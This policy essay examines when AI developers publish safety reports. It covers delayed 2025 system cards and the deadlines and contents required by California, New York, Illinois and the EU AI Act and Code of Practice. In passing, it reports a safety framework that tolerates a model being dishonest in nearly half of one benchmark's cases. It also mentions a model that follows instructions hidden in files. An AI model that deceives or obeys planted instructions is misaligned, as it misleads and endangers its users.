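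xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the line "Last updated: August 20, 2025", 42 days after the launch. The gap could be somewhat different, since an update date is not a publication date and TIME still described the report as missing on 29 August.

xAI seems to have offered no reason for the wait. It could hardly have borrowed OpenAI's, because the card declares that xAI's models "push the frontier of AI capabilities". One possibility is that the company wanted to finish its safety framework first. The two documents came out together, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and the card presents its approach to risk as following the framework. If so, the wait did not buy much. AI Lab Watch singles out the framework's test for misalignment, under which xAI may deploy a model that is dishonest in just under half of the cases on one benchmark.

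xAI's gap is the longest of the four, but it is also the hardest to call a breach. The company is not among the 16 signatories of the White House commitments, so it never promised a report on each new model. It did sign at Seoul, but the commitments made there set no date for the promised transparency.

Whether the promise served its purpose is a separate question. Microsoft tested Grok 4 and found it less aligned than the other models it evaluated and sells directly through its Azure cloud service. Grok 4 had a higher risk of harmful output and scored lower on resisting misuse. A business choosing a model in July would have wanted to know about these weaknesses.

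### The parliamentarians' letter to Google

Of the four releases, Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the most organised protest. On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 British parliamentarians from several parties. Three more have signed since. In *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories accuse Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They reject the "experimental" label, arguing that a company has deployed a frontier system "in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it.

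They asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish a timeline for future safety reports. They also asked it to name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release and to give the dates of their work. The first two requests would have closed the gaps in the Seoul text that Google had used.

The letter overstates the delay, placing the model card's publication "a month later" when the wait was 22 days. PauseAI is more careful in its supporting paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, where it argues that late publication broke the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. It alleges an explicit violation only of a different promise, to explain whether outsiders such as governments take part in testing. So even Google's accusers did not claim that the delay broke the literal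 terms of the Seoul commitments.

Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made at Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. It told TIME that these included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The parliamentarians thus got some of the information they wanted about Gemini 2.5 Pro five months after its release. Google also acknowledged that it had given the model to the institute only after 25 March. In its reported statement, it did not define deployment or give a timeline.

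The British government had been milder than its backbenchers. In July a member of Parliament asked for its assessment of Google's compliance for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", and that the institute was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

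### What the scoring study measured

Four disputed launches don't show how well companies kept their promises in general. Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure this, scoring all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the text. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase describes. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

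Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers name the commitments' ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement.

Companies scored 53% overall on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On the public reporting commitment, which has seven indicators, the average was 64%. Anthropic scored 100%, Google 86% and OpenAI 71%. Google lost one point for not reporting the adversarial tests it used to decide on deployment, and OpenAI lost two for not reporting limitations and appropriate uses.

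The gap between capability and safety reporting matters more for safety than the average score. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations. The others may have done the work without writing about it, but missing reports count for more here than in most such studies because the companies had promised to publish.

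The study did not measure when documents appeared, so a card published six weeks after launch would earn the same points as one published on launch day. Its evidence also ends a month before deep research came out. Google's 86% is therefore compatible with the 22-day wait for Gemini's card. An earlier, less thorough check produced similar results on content. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six answered. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as clearer progress on testing and watermarking than on public reporting.

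### A baseline for the laws

Before any American statute applied, developers that launched a model before documenting it took about three to six weeks to publish the documentation, and they could decide to publish no system card at all. The consequence was bad press. Releases since January 2026 can be compared with that three-to-six-week delay, provided the count again starts when the first outside customers get access.

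The figure is rough. It rests on four releases by three companies, which journalists and campaigners picked out because the documents were missing, so it can't be used to estimate what share of the year's releases were late. TIME notes that GPT-5 and other recent OpenAI launches had a safety report on the same day. The parliamentarians' letter was addressed to Google partly because of the company's location. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told the magazine that the group had concerns about other companies too and had picked the one with its AI laboratory in London.

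Public criticism could also explain any improvement. A company that was heavily criticized in the press in 2025 had a reason to publish promptly in 2026 whether or not a law required it.

For these reasons, same-day system cards for flagship models would be weak evidence that the laws are working, since OpenAI already published them for some launches without a legal requirement. Better evidence will come from releases like those that lacked system cards at launch in 2025, such as previews for paying customers or models that a developer ranks below its best.

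## What California, New York and Illinois require at release

California's SB 53 sets a deadline, which the voluntary pledges did not. Its section on documents, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Roughly, deploying a model means making it available to outsiders for purposes other than development or testing. New York and Illinois adopted the same deadline in the same words, so none of the three laws allows developers to publish the report after deployment. Developers have much more freedom over what the report contains.

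### What the report must contain in California

The deadline is strict, but it gives readers no time to prepare. In the earlier hypothetical, the hospital would have had the system card on 1 March instead of 22 March, but it would have had to read the card that day to use it in its decision. The statute also does not define "concurrently". A developer that opened access at 9 a.m. and posted its report at 5 p.m. could argue that it had complied.

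Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish the seven items of basic product information, such as the model's release date and supported languages. A start-up could list them on half a page without having tested the model. The release date is the most useful item for checking whether a report was published on time, because it can be compared with the report's publication date, but the report doesn't have to state that date. A card with only a "last updated" line, like xAI's for Grok 4, would still be acceptable, and outsiders would have to look for archived copies of the page to find out when it first appeared.

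A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework. The requirement covers only assessments conducted under that framework, and the statute sets no length or level of detail for the summaries. One sentence stating that the model stayed below the company's threshold for biological weapons is arguably a summary of a result, although readers wouldn't learn how close the model came to the threshold.

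A system card can serve as the report, but it would be incomplete without the supported languages. The statute encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practices in these reports.

### How the developer's framework shapes the report

The substance of the four summaries depends on a framework that the developer writes. SB 53 requires this framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer uses outside evaluators, how it weighs test results when deciding whether to deploy, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The statute does not set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities or prescribe any test.

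Suppose company A's framework requires tests on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control for every new model, and requires an outside laboratory to repeat the biology tests. Company B's framework requires only that its own staff fill in a questionnaire about the same three dangers. Company A has to summarise three sets of tests and describe the laboratory's role, while company B has to summarise the questionnaire and state that no outsider took part. If both follow their frameworks and publish on launch day, both appear to have met the rule on transparency reports.

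California's legislators knew when they voted that SB 53 left the content of safety disclosures largely to developers. A September 2025 staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in July that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and will then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

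Developers have some freedom in writing their frameworks, but each framework must describe how the company identifies models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statutory definition of that risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight, so a framework that ignored cyberattacks would probably be defective. The developer must also comply with its framework, so company A could not skip the outside biology tests it promised just because its launch date was close. This duty gives companies a reason to promise less, since company B has far fewer commitments it could violate.

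As with the voluntary pledges, the argument for this freedom is that a fixed list of tests soon goes out of date. Governor Gavin Newsom similarly argued that regulation has to keep pace with the technology in his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk. But this freedom also makes reports hard to compare. According to the committee's analysis, system cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which can make some models look safer than others when they are not. SB 53 only partly solves this problem, because it gives large developers common headings but not common tests.

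### Changes to the framework, and risks from internal use

Some of SB 53's deadlines do not depend on a launch. A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year but needs to update it only "as appropriate". If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Because developers have 30 days to publish a revised framework, readers may be unable to fully interpret a transparency report released in the meantime. Suppose a developer raises its threshold for cyberattack risk on 1 March and releases a model on 5 March with a transparency report stating that the model is below the threshold. The developer has until 31 March to publish the revised framework, so for up to 26 days readers could be comparing the result with the old threshold. If the report did not mention the change, the developer might break the rule against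 misleading statements, but the section does not expressly require it to publish the new framework with the model.

Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give to the office in writing. The office does not have to approve the schedule. According to the text in AGORA, the office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

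According to the committee's analysis, the state wanted this information because the most serious risks may appear well before deployment, when no transparency report exists. If a company starts using a model internally on 1 March, assesses its risks that month and releases it on 1 September, the state should have a summary by about June on the default schedule, while the public may have to wait until September. One weakness is that the duty applies to "any assessment", so a developer that has made none arguably has nothing to send. It would then have to reconcile that with its framework, which must describe how it assesses risks from internal use.

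### How the California bill changed before it passed

The deadline barely changed as the bill went through the legislature in 2025. In July it was already "before or concurrently with" deployment, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In August the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) paraphrased this as "before or at the same time". The last Senate analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, shortened it to "before deploying". Read literally, that would rule out publication at the moment of launch, but it is a loose summary, since the enacted text kept "concurrently".

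The audit duty stayed in the bill for about seven weeks. The privacy committee added it on 16 July, with a start date in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. According to the Appropriations analysis, an independent auditor would have reported each year on whether a large developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol (the bill's earlier name for the framework), and would have sent the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing.

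Amendments dated 5 September removed the audit. The committee's September analysis lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and Anthropic supported it. The bill had changed so much on the Assembly floor that Assembly rules required another committee hearing on 11 September, as Bauer-Kahan explained in the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

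The report's required contents also shrank. The July version required a large developer to publish the results of its risk assessments and those of any outside assessor it had hired, rather than summaries. The developer had to disclose how much access the assessor had before deployment, for how long, and any limits on what the assessor could tell the public or the government. If deploying the model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer also had to explain why it was going ahead. On outside assessors, the enacted law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which may not include how long they had access to the model.

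As late as August, the bill required developers to publish assessments of internal use on a schedule set in their own protocols. Later changes to the bill made these assessments confidential.

The amendments also changed which models and companies the law covers. Under the July amendments, a company that had trained one model above the compute threshold would have had to report on every new foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), including those below the threshold. The enacted law covers only models above the threshold, so a model that its developer ranks below its best, such as GPT-4.1, may need no report if it used less compute than the threshold. The revenue threshold for the full duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. In exchange, frontier developers below the revenue threshold, which the July amendments would have exempted, must publish the seven basic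 items.

The deadline that remained is easier to meet than the July version would have been, because a company can more easily write a short summary by launch day than a full account of its assessments and its reasons for deploying.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois copied California's seven basic items and four risk summaries almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together set a de facto national standard, because large developers will operate in all three states. This seems right for the transparency report, since one well-made system card could satisfy all three laws. The laws differ mostly in the duties around the report.

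| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency report | Before or at deployment | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" them | California's wording, from 1 January 2028 |
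| Framework upkeep | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Internal-use summaries to the state | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the state office accepts | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule; unclear whether the agency must agree |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
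| Disclosure statement on the company | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| State office can add publication duties | No | Yes | No |

### New York: registration and rule-making

New York's law came to resemble California's late in the process. The legislature passed its own version in June 2025. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that pressure from the technology industry then conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final deal replaced much of the text with California's but kept several important provisions. The March 2026 amendment also delayed the law's effective date, originally 90 days after it became law. The quotations and details below come from the New York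 State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

New York's framework rule differs from California's mainly in the words "in detail". A single vague paragraph on how a company protects its model weights might meet California's requirement but not New York's. Companies are unlikely to write a separate framework for each state, so New York's wording could raise the standard elsewhere from 2027. The size of that effect depends on what New York's officials and courts accept as detailed.

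A large frontier developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and three points of contact, but nothing about a model's risks. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information changes materially. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list is useful because outsiders often cannot tell how much compute a company used in training, and so whether it owes a full transparency report.

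The state office that runs the scheme can also make rules. If it decides that further reporting or publication requirements would serve safety and transparency, it may consider them. For example, developers might have to provide information after a serious incident or send their frameworks to the office. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* interprets this as authority to issue such requirements by regulation. New York might therefore be able to require some of the disclosures that California cut, such as how long outside evaluators had access to a model, without a new statute. California's legislature, by contrast, removed a proposed power for the attorney general to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and had the Department of Technology make recommendations instead.

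### Illinois: an outside audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 as part of a push for the states to create a national framework in place of federal rules, Capitol News Illinois reported. The law's yearly audit requirement is its most significant departure from the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California had dropped a similar requirement under pressure from opponents less than a year earlier, but the Illinois bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Their support weakens the argument that developers would find any audit requirement unacceptable, though they are only two companies.

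The Illinois audit is broader than the one California dropped, which would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol. Under the Illinois statute, the auditor checks compliance with the whole section on documents, including the deadline for transparency reports. It is the only one of the three laws that requires routine outside checks on whether reports were published on time.

The auditor must be able to see unredacted versions of the published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, which might not include a system card published a few hours late.

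The developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, but the statute sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If a company hired an auditor on 1 January 2028 and received the report on 1 October, the public might not see either document until 31 October. A card that was late in early 2028 could go unmentioned in any audit for most of the year.

Illinois also requires the four risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format, so that others can check claims about models more easily. The act doesn't define the format. A system card meets the rules on contents if it includes the required information, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the format rule. A developer that publishes its card only as scanned images would probably not meet the format rule. It is less clear whether a card with searchable text would.

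Another Illinois provision could eventually weaken the deadline. All three states let developers meet some duties by following a federal standard that the state has designated. In California and New York, this option covers only the reporting of safety incidents. In Illinois, it can cover the entire act if the federal standard has equivalent rules on incident reports and audits, and an equivalent approach to catastrophic risk. These conditions do not expressly include a public report at deployment. Illinois officials could require one as part of an "equivalent" approach, but they could also designate a federal standard without one.

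### Which Illinois duties start in 2027

Law firms describe the Illinois start dates differently. Wilson Sonsini says most provisions take effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes "many substantive compliance obligations beginning in 2028". Davis Wright Tremaine says the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties start in 2027 and the framework and audit requirements in 2028. Its summary gives no date for the transparency report.

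The enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly supports Wilson Sonsini's account. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only two duties start later. The framework is due from 1 January 2028, and the audit duty begins on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The transparency report, the internal-use summaries and the incident reports have no separate date, so they start with the act in 2027. The disclosure statement has an explicit date, also 1 January 2027. The confusion may arise because the transparency report is in a section headed "Frontier AI framework" that opens with "Beginning January 1, 2028". Those words apply to the first subsection, on the framework, and not to the later subsection on the report.

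In 2027, a large developer must summarise the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, a year before Illinois requires it to have a framework. Few if any companies should be able to argue that they have no framework and therefore nothing to summarise. California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since January 2026, and the Illinois definition covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whichever state's law prompted the company to write them.

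## What the EU requires, by when, and who sees it

The EU requires developers to send their fullest report on a model's dangers to the AI Office by launch day. This report must contain far more than the report on a new model that the three American states require developers to publish by launch day, but the public may never see any version of it.

The EU's AI Act is binding and lists what providers (the Act's term for companies that develop a model and put it on the market) must document. The Code of Practice turns those duties into procedures, many with deadlines. The European Commission calls the code voluntary and says that enforcement for companies that sign it will focus on whether they follow it.

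### The documents in the AI Act

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models of every size. The AI Office's guidelines on which models count as general-purpose include a threshold of 10^23 training operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). That is a thousandth of the threshold in the American state laws.

The technical documentation is the longest of the Act's documents. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to write it, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. *Annex XI* lists the contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the reasons for the main design choices, the origin of the training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must add its evaluation methods and results and describe any adversarial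 testing. Nobody outside the company sees the documentation unless an official asks for it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Companies that plan to build their own AI systems on the model get a shorter document. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists practical matters such as the model's intended tasks, the software it works with, the maximum size of its inputs and the type of data it was trained on, but not energy use, computing power or test results. In the earlier hypothetical, a software firm building a patient-records product on the model could claim this document, but a hospital that merely subscribed to the model probably could not. Even the firm might not learn that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in files,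 although Article 53 requires the information to give such firms a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", and a known weakness of this kind is arguably a limitation.

Article 53 requires providers to publish only one document, a summary of the content used to train the model, using a template from the AI Office. The article sets no date for publishing it. The summary is useful to an author who wants to know whether a company trained on novels, but it doesn't describe what the model can do or how it behaved in tests.

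Providers of open-source models have to publish the training summary too, but they can skip the technical documentation and the document for other companies if they release the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence. They lose this exception if the model poses systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets the Act's only deadline in days or weeks for any of these documents. A provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A model meets this condition if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes of any model above its compute threshold. A developer may know before training starts that a model will cross the threshold, so the notice can be due months before the model is finished.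 The provider may argue in the notice that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when no one has notified it.

The notice stays with the Commission, but the Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection. An outsider could learn from the list that a provider has extra duties for a model, but not whether the provider has met them.

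Article 55 contains those extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model, document its adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Model Report and all its deadlines come from the code, as the article does not mention a report on each model at launch.

| Document | Which models | When it is due under the Act | Who receives it | Does the public see it? |
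|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53, Annex XI) | All general-purpose models, except open-source ones without systemic risk | No date | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Information for companies building on the model (Article 53, Annex XII) | Same | No date | Companies that intend to build the model into an AI system | No |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | All general-purpose models | No date in the article | Everyone | Yes |
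| Notice of systemic risk (Article 52) | Models that meet the condition | Within two weeks | The Commission | No, but the Commission must list the models |
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 55) | Models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |

An amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), simplified parts of the Act. The consolidated text from later that month still includes the two-week deadline and the requirement for the Article 53 documents.

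### The Transparency chapter: one form, three sets of readers

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) gives some of the missing dates. Signatories promise to have all the documentation ready when they place a model on the market, roughly when they first make it available in the EU.

The chapter combines the technical documentation and the information for other companies in a single form. Each item has boxes showing whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. For example, only the AI Office gets the exact number of parameters, while the other readers get a range such as "more than a trillion". Figures on energy use go to the AI Office and national authorities but not to companies. The form recommends 20 words on the model's architecture and 400 on how the company trained it.

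The provider enters the dates on which it first released the model through any channel and placed it on the EU market, which would help anyone measuring a timing gap. The form also carries a version number and the date it was last updated, which makes it better evidence than California's undated transparency report. But the public has no right to see the form. The chapter only encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the information.

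Signatories must update the documentation when the relevant facts change, including when they release a new version of the model. They must also keep the old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market, so an official investigating an accident in 2035 could still read what a company wrote in 2027.

The deadline for answering a request depends on who makes it. The AI Office sets the deadline in each request, and it must state its legal basis and purpose and ask only for what it strictly needs. Companies building on the model should get the standard information without asking. If they need more to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory must reply within a reasonable time and at most 14 days after receiving the request, except in exceptional circumstances. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also applies the 14-day limit to the standard documentation,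 which would let a signatory wait two weeks before sharing documents that, under the form, it should provide proactively.

The form doesn't cover the detailed safety evaluations that Annex XI demands for systemic-risk models. Those belong to the code's longest chapter.

### The Safety and Security chapter: the exact deadlines

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) ties most of its deadlines to either the notice to the Commission or the model's release on the market. For example, a company might approve a training run on 1 March 2027 that it knows will pass 10^25 operations, then launch the finished model in the EU on 1 September.

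| Step | Deadline | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after the company knows the model will meet the condition | 15 March 2027 |
| Confirm the safety framework | Four weeks after the notice, and at least two weeks before market placement | 12 April 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after confirming it | 19 April 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By market placement | 1 September 2027 |
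| Give it the full report, if the AI Office accepts a delay | Up to 15 business days later | 22 September 2027 |
| Give it an updated report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions | 1 March 2028 |

A framework is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own rules require. The second limit on confirming it, two weeks before launch, matters only when a company launches within six weeks of its notice. In the example, the company must confirm its framework by 12 April, long before the second limit of 18 August. Either way, the AI Office should have the unredacted framework for at least a week before anyone in the EU can use the model. The deadline probably matters most for a company's first systemic-risk model, since the framework will already exist for later ones.

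After that, signatories review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that it no longer works or that they have stopped following it. They give each update a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes, and send it to the AI Office within five business days of finalizing it.

The code requires a company to create a Model Report before placing the model on the market and to give the AI Office access to it by the time of placement. The company can send the report through a secure channel or supply a public link. It may redact only what national security law requires it to.

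The report is much more demanding than the summaries California requires. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must provide all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explain how it ran and scored each test. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. It must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

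A company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. It must still submit an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and describing anything about the model that changes the wider risks from AI, such as a new training method that other companies might copy. It can leave the test results and the account of the safeguards for the full report.

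Fifteen business days is three weeks, close to the shortest delays of 2025. If the code had applied to Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company would have missed even the extended deadline by a day. But the code allows a narrower delay than Google's, because signatories must complete the full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, even if the AI Office lets them file late. The three weeks are therefore for paperwork, not testing. They would hardly be enough for testing anyway, since the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of evaluation.

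It is less clear how the delay fits with the duty to create the report before launch. Under a strict reading, a company would have to finish the report, keep it for three weeks and then send it. The drafters more likely meant to let companies finish writing after launch, but the text doesn't say so.

The company must create the report before release and deliver it by the moment of release, unless the AI Office agrees that it can arrive shortly afterwards. Published summaries of the code disagree about this deadline, and the two cited here are each partly right. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) places the report's submission "when or shortly after" release, while the *Overview of the Code of Practice* has it due before release.

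Updates to the report have their own deadlines. If a company learns something that seriously undermines its case for the model's safety, it should finish updating the report "within a reasonable amount of time". If the company caused the problem by deliberately changing the model, it must finish the update before making the changed model available. In both cases, the AI Office gets access within five business days of the company confirming the update. If a company confirms the update and releases the changed model on the same Friday, customers could have the model for a week before the AI Office sees the report.

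The six-monthly update applies even when nothing has gone wrong, but only to a company's most capable models on the market. A company can skip it if the model and its capabilities have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model for every risk the company has identified.

The shortest deadlines are for reporting serious incidents. Once signatories learn that their model was involved, they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

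### On time in Brussels, invisible everywhere else

A signatory could meet every deadline in the table without publishing anything about the model's risks. A separate measure in the code requires signatories to publish summarised versions of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. A signatory may leave out sensitive commercial information and any details that would make the safeguards easier to defeat.

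The measure sets no deadline, so a company that decides a summary is necessary could publish it at launch or months later. The measure also doesn't name anyone to decide whether a summary is necessary, so in practice the company decides first. The company could reason that the AI Office already has the full report and that publishing a shorter version would not reduce the risk further.

A decent reply to that reasoning is that users who know about a weakness can guard against it, and outside researchers can find mistakes in a company's tests that a small government office might miss. On that view, a summary is nearly always "necessary" for a model dangerous enough to need a Model Report. The code's opening statements support this reading to some extent, since under them, signatories should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But a narrower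 reading of the measure is not obviously wrong.

The chapter expressly exempts a model from publication if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with its report already submitted to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. For each risk, the new model must then meet three conditions: the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and nothing known about its design suggests greater danger.

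OpenAI justified publishing no system card for GPT-4.1 with a looser version of this exemption, comparing overall ability where the code requires a comparison for each risk. GPT-4.1 scored higher than the older o1 on a software-repair benchmark, so a company using o1 as the reference would have had trouble claiming the exemption for cyberattacks if that benchmark counted as relevant. The code is stricter on this point than the 2023 White House pledge. An exempt model still needs a Model Report, in which the company must justify the exemption to the AI Office.

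The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, wants the code to serve readers outside government. Its *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* proposes requirements that include public transparency reporting. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that even the AI Office lacks some information, because companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. For signatories, this is slightly overstated. Their Model Report must explain how the company decided to proceed, and they must also record their "key decisions" and show them to the AI Office on request. For everyone else the criticism holds, because readers of a public summary would learn none of this.

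Confidentiality also has a benefit. A company is more likely to hand over raw samples from a test of its model's biological weapons risk, or its plans for the next six months, if rivals and attackers cannot read them. If every Model Report had to be public, companies would probably push for less detailed ones. American legislators made roughly the opposite choice, requiring a public document but allowing it to be a few sentences long.

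For the largest models, the Californian and EU rules complement each other. A large frontier developer that launches a model in both places on the same day must publish a summary of the risks under California's rules and give the AI Office a full account under the EU's. Because the Californian summary is public, people in the EU can read it too.

If a model falls between the European and American compute thresholds, its developer must give the AI Office a Model Report if it has signed the code. The American state laws do not require the developer to publish anything about the model, and in Europe it must publish only the summary of training content unless it judges that more is necessary.

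### Who signed, and what the others must show

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, with more than 1,400 participants, according to the Commission. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, and within a week Soder and Prović listed OpenAI and Mistral as signatories. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and some smaller companies also signed that summer.

A company can sign some chapters and not others. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it accepted the deadlines for the framework and the Model Report but must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on documentation and copyright. The deadlines are a real change for xAI, which was slow to publish a card for Grok 4, but they benefit the AI Office more than the public. xAI could give the Office its next Model Report on launch day and still make users wait as long as they did for the Grok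 4 card.

Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission says the code adds no obligations and only helps companies meet existing ones. Meta has a point about the text, since Article 55 doesn't require a Model Report, six-monthly updates or a deadline of five business days. The Commission replies that no company has to accept those terms, because the Act allows other ways of complying.

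Under Articles 53 and 55, a non-signatory must instead "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Latham & Watkins say the company carries the burden of proof and must show the AI Office how its own measures meet the Act's requirements. The firm expects the AI Office to look for standards comparable to those in the code, but notes that holding non-signatories to the code itself would undermine the code's voluntary nature.

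This leaves non-signatories with fewer fixed dates. They must still notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Act's duties to evaluate models and report incidents still apply to them, but no rule requires them to hand over a report by launch day. If Meta put a systemic-risk model on the EU market and gave the AI Office a full safety report a month later, the AI Office would have to argue that Meta's methods were inadequate, whereas it could point to a missed deadline if a signatory did the same.

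But refusing to sign has disadvantages. Soder and Prović expect that companies using other methods may face more scrutiny, and the AI Office takes a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. In the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Signatories can still face enforcement, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

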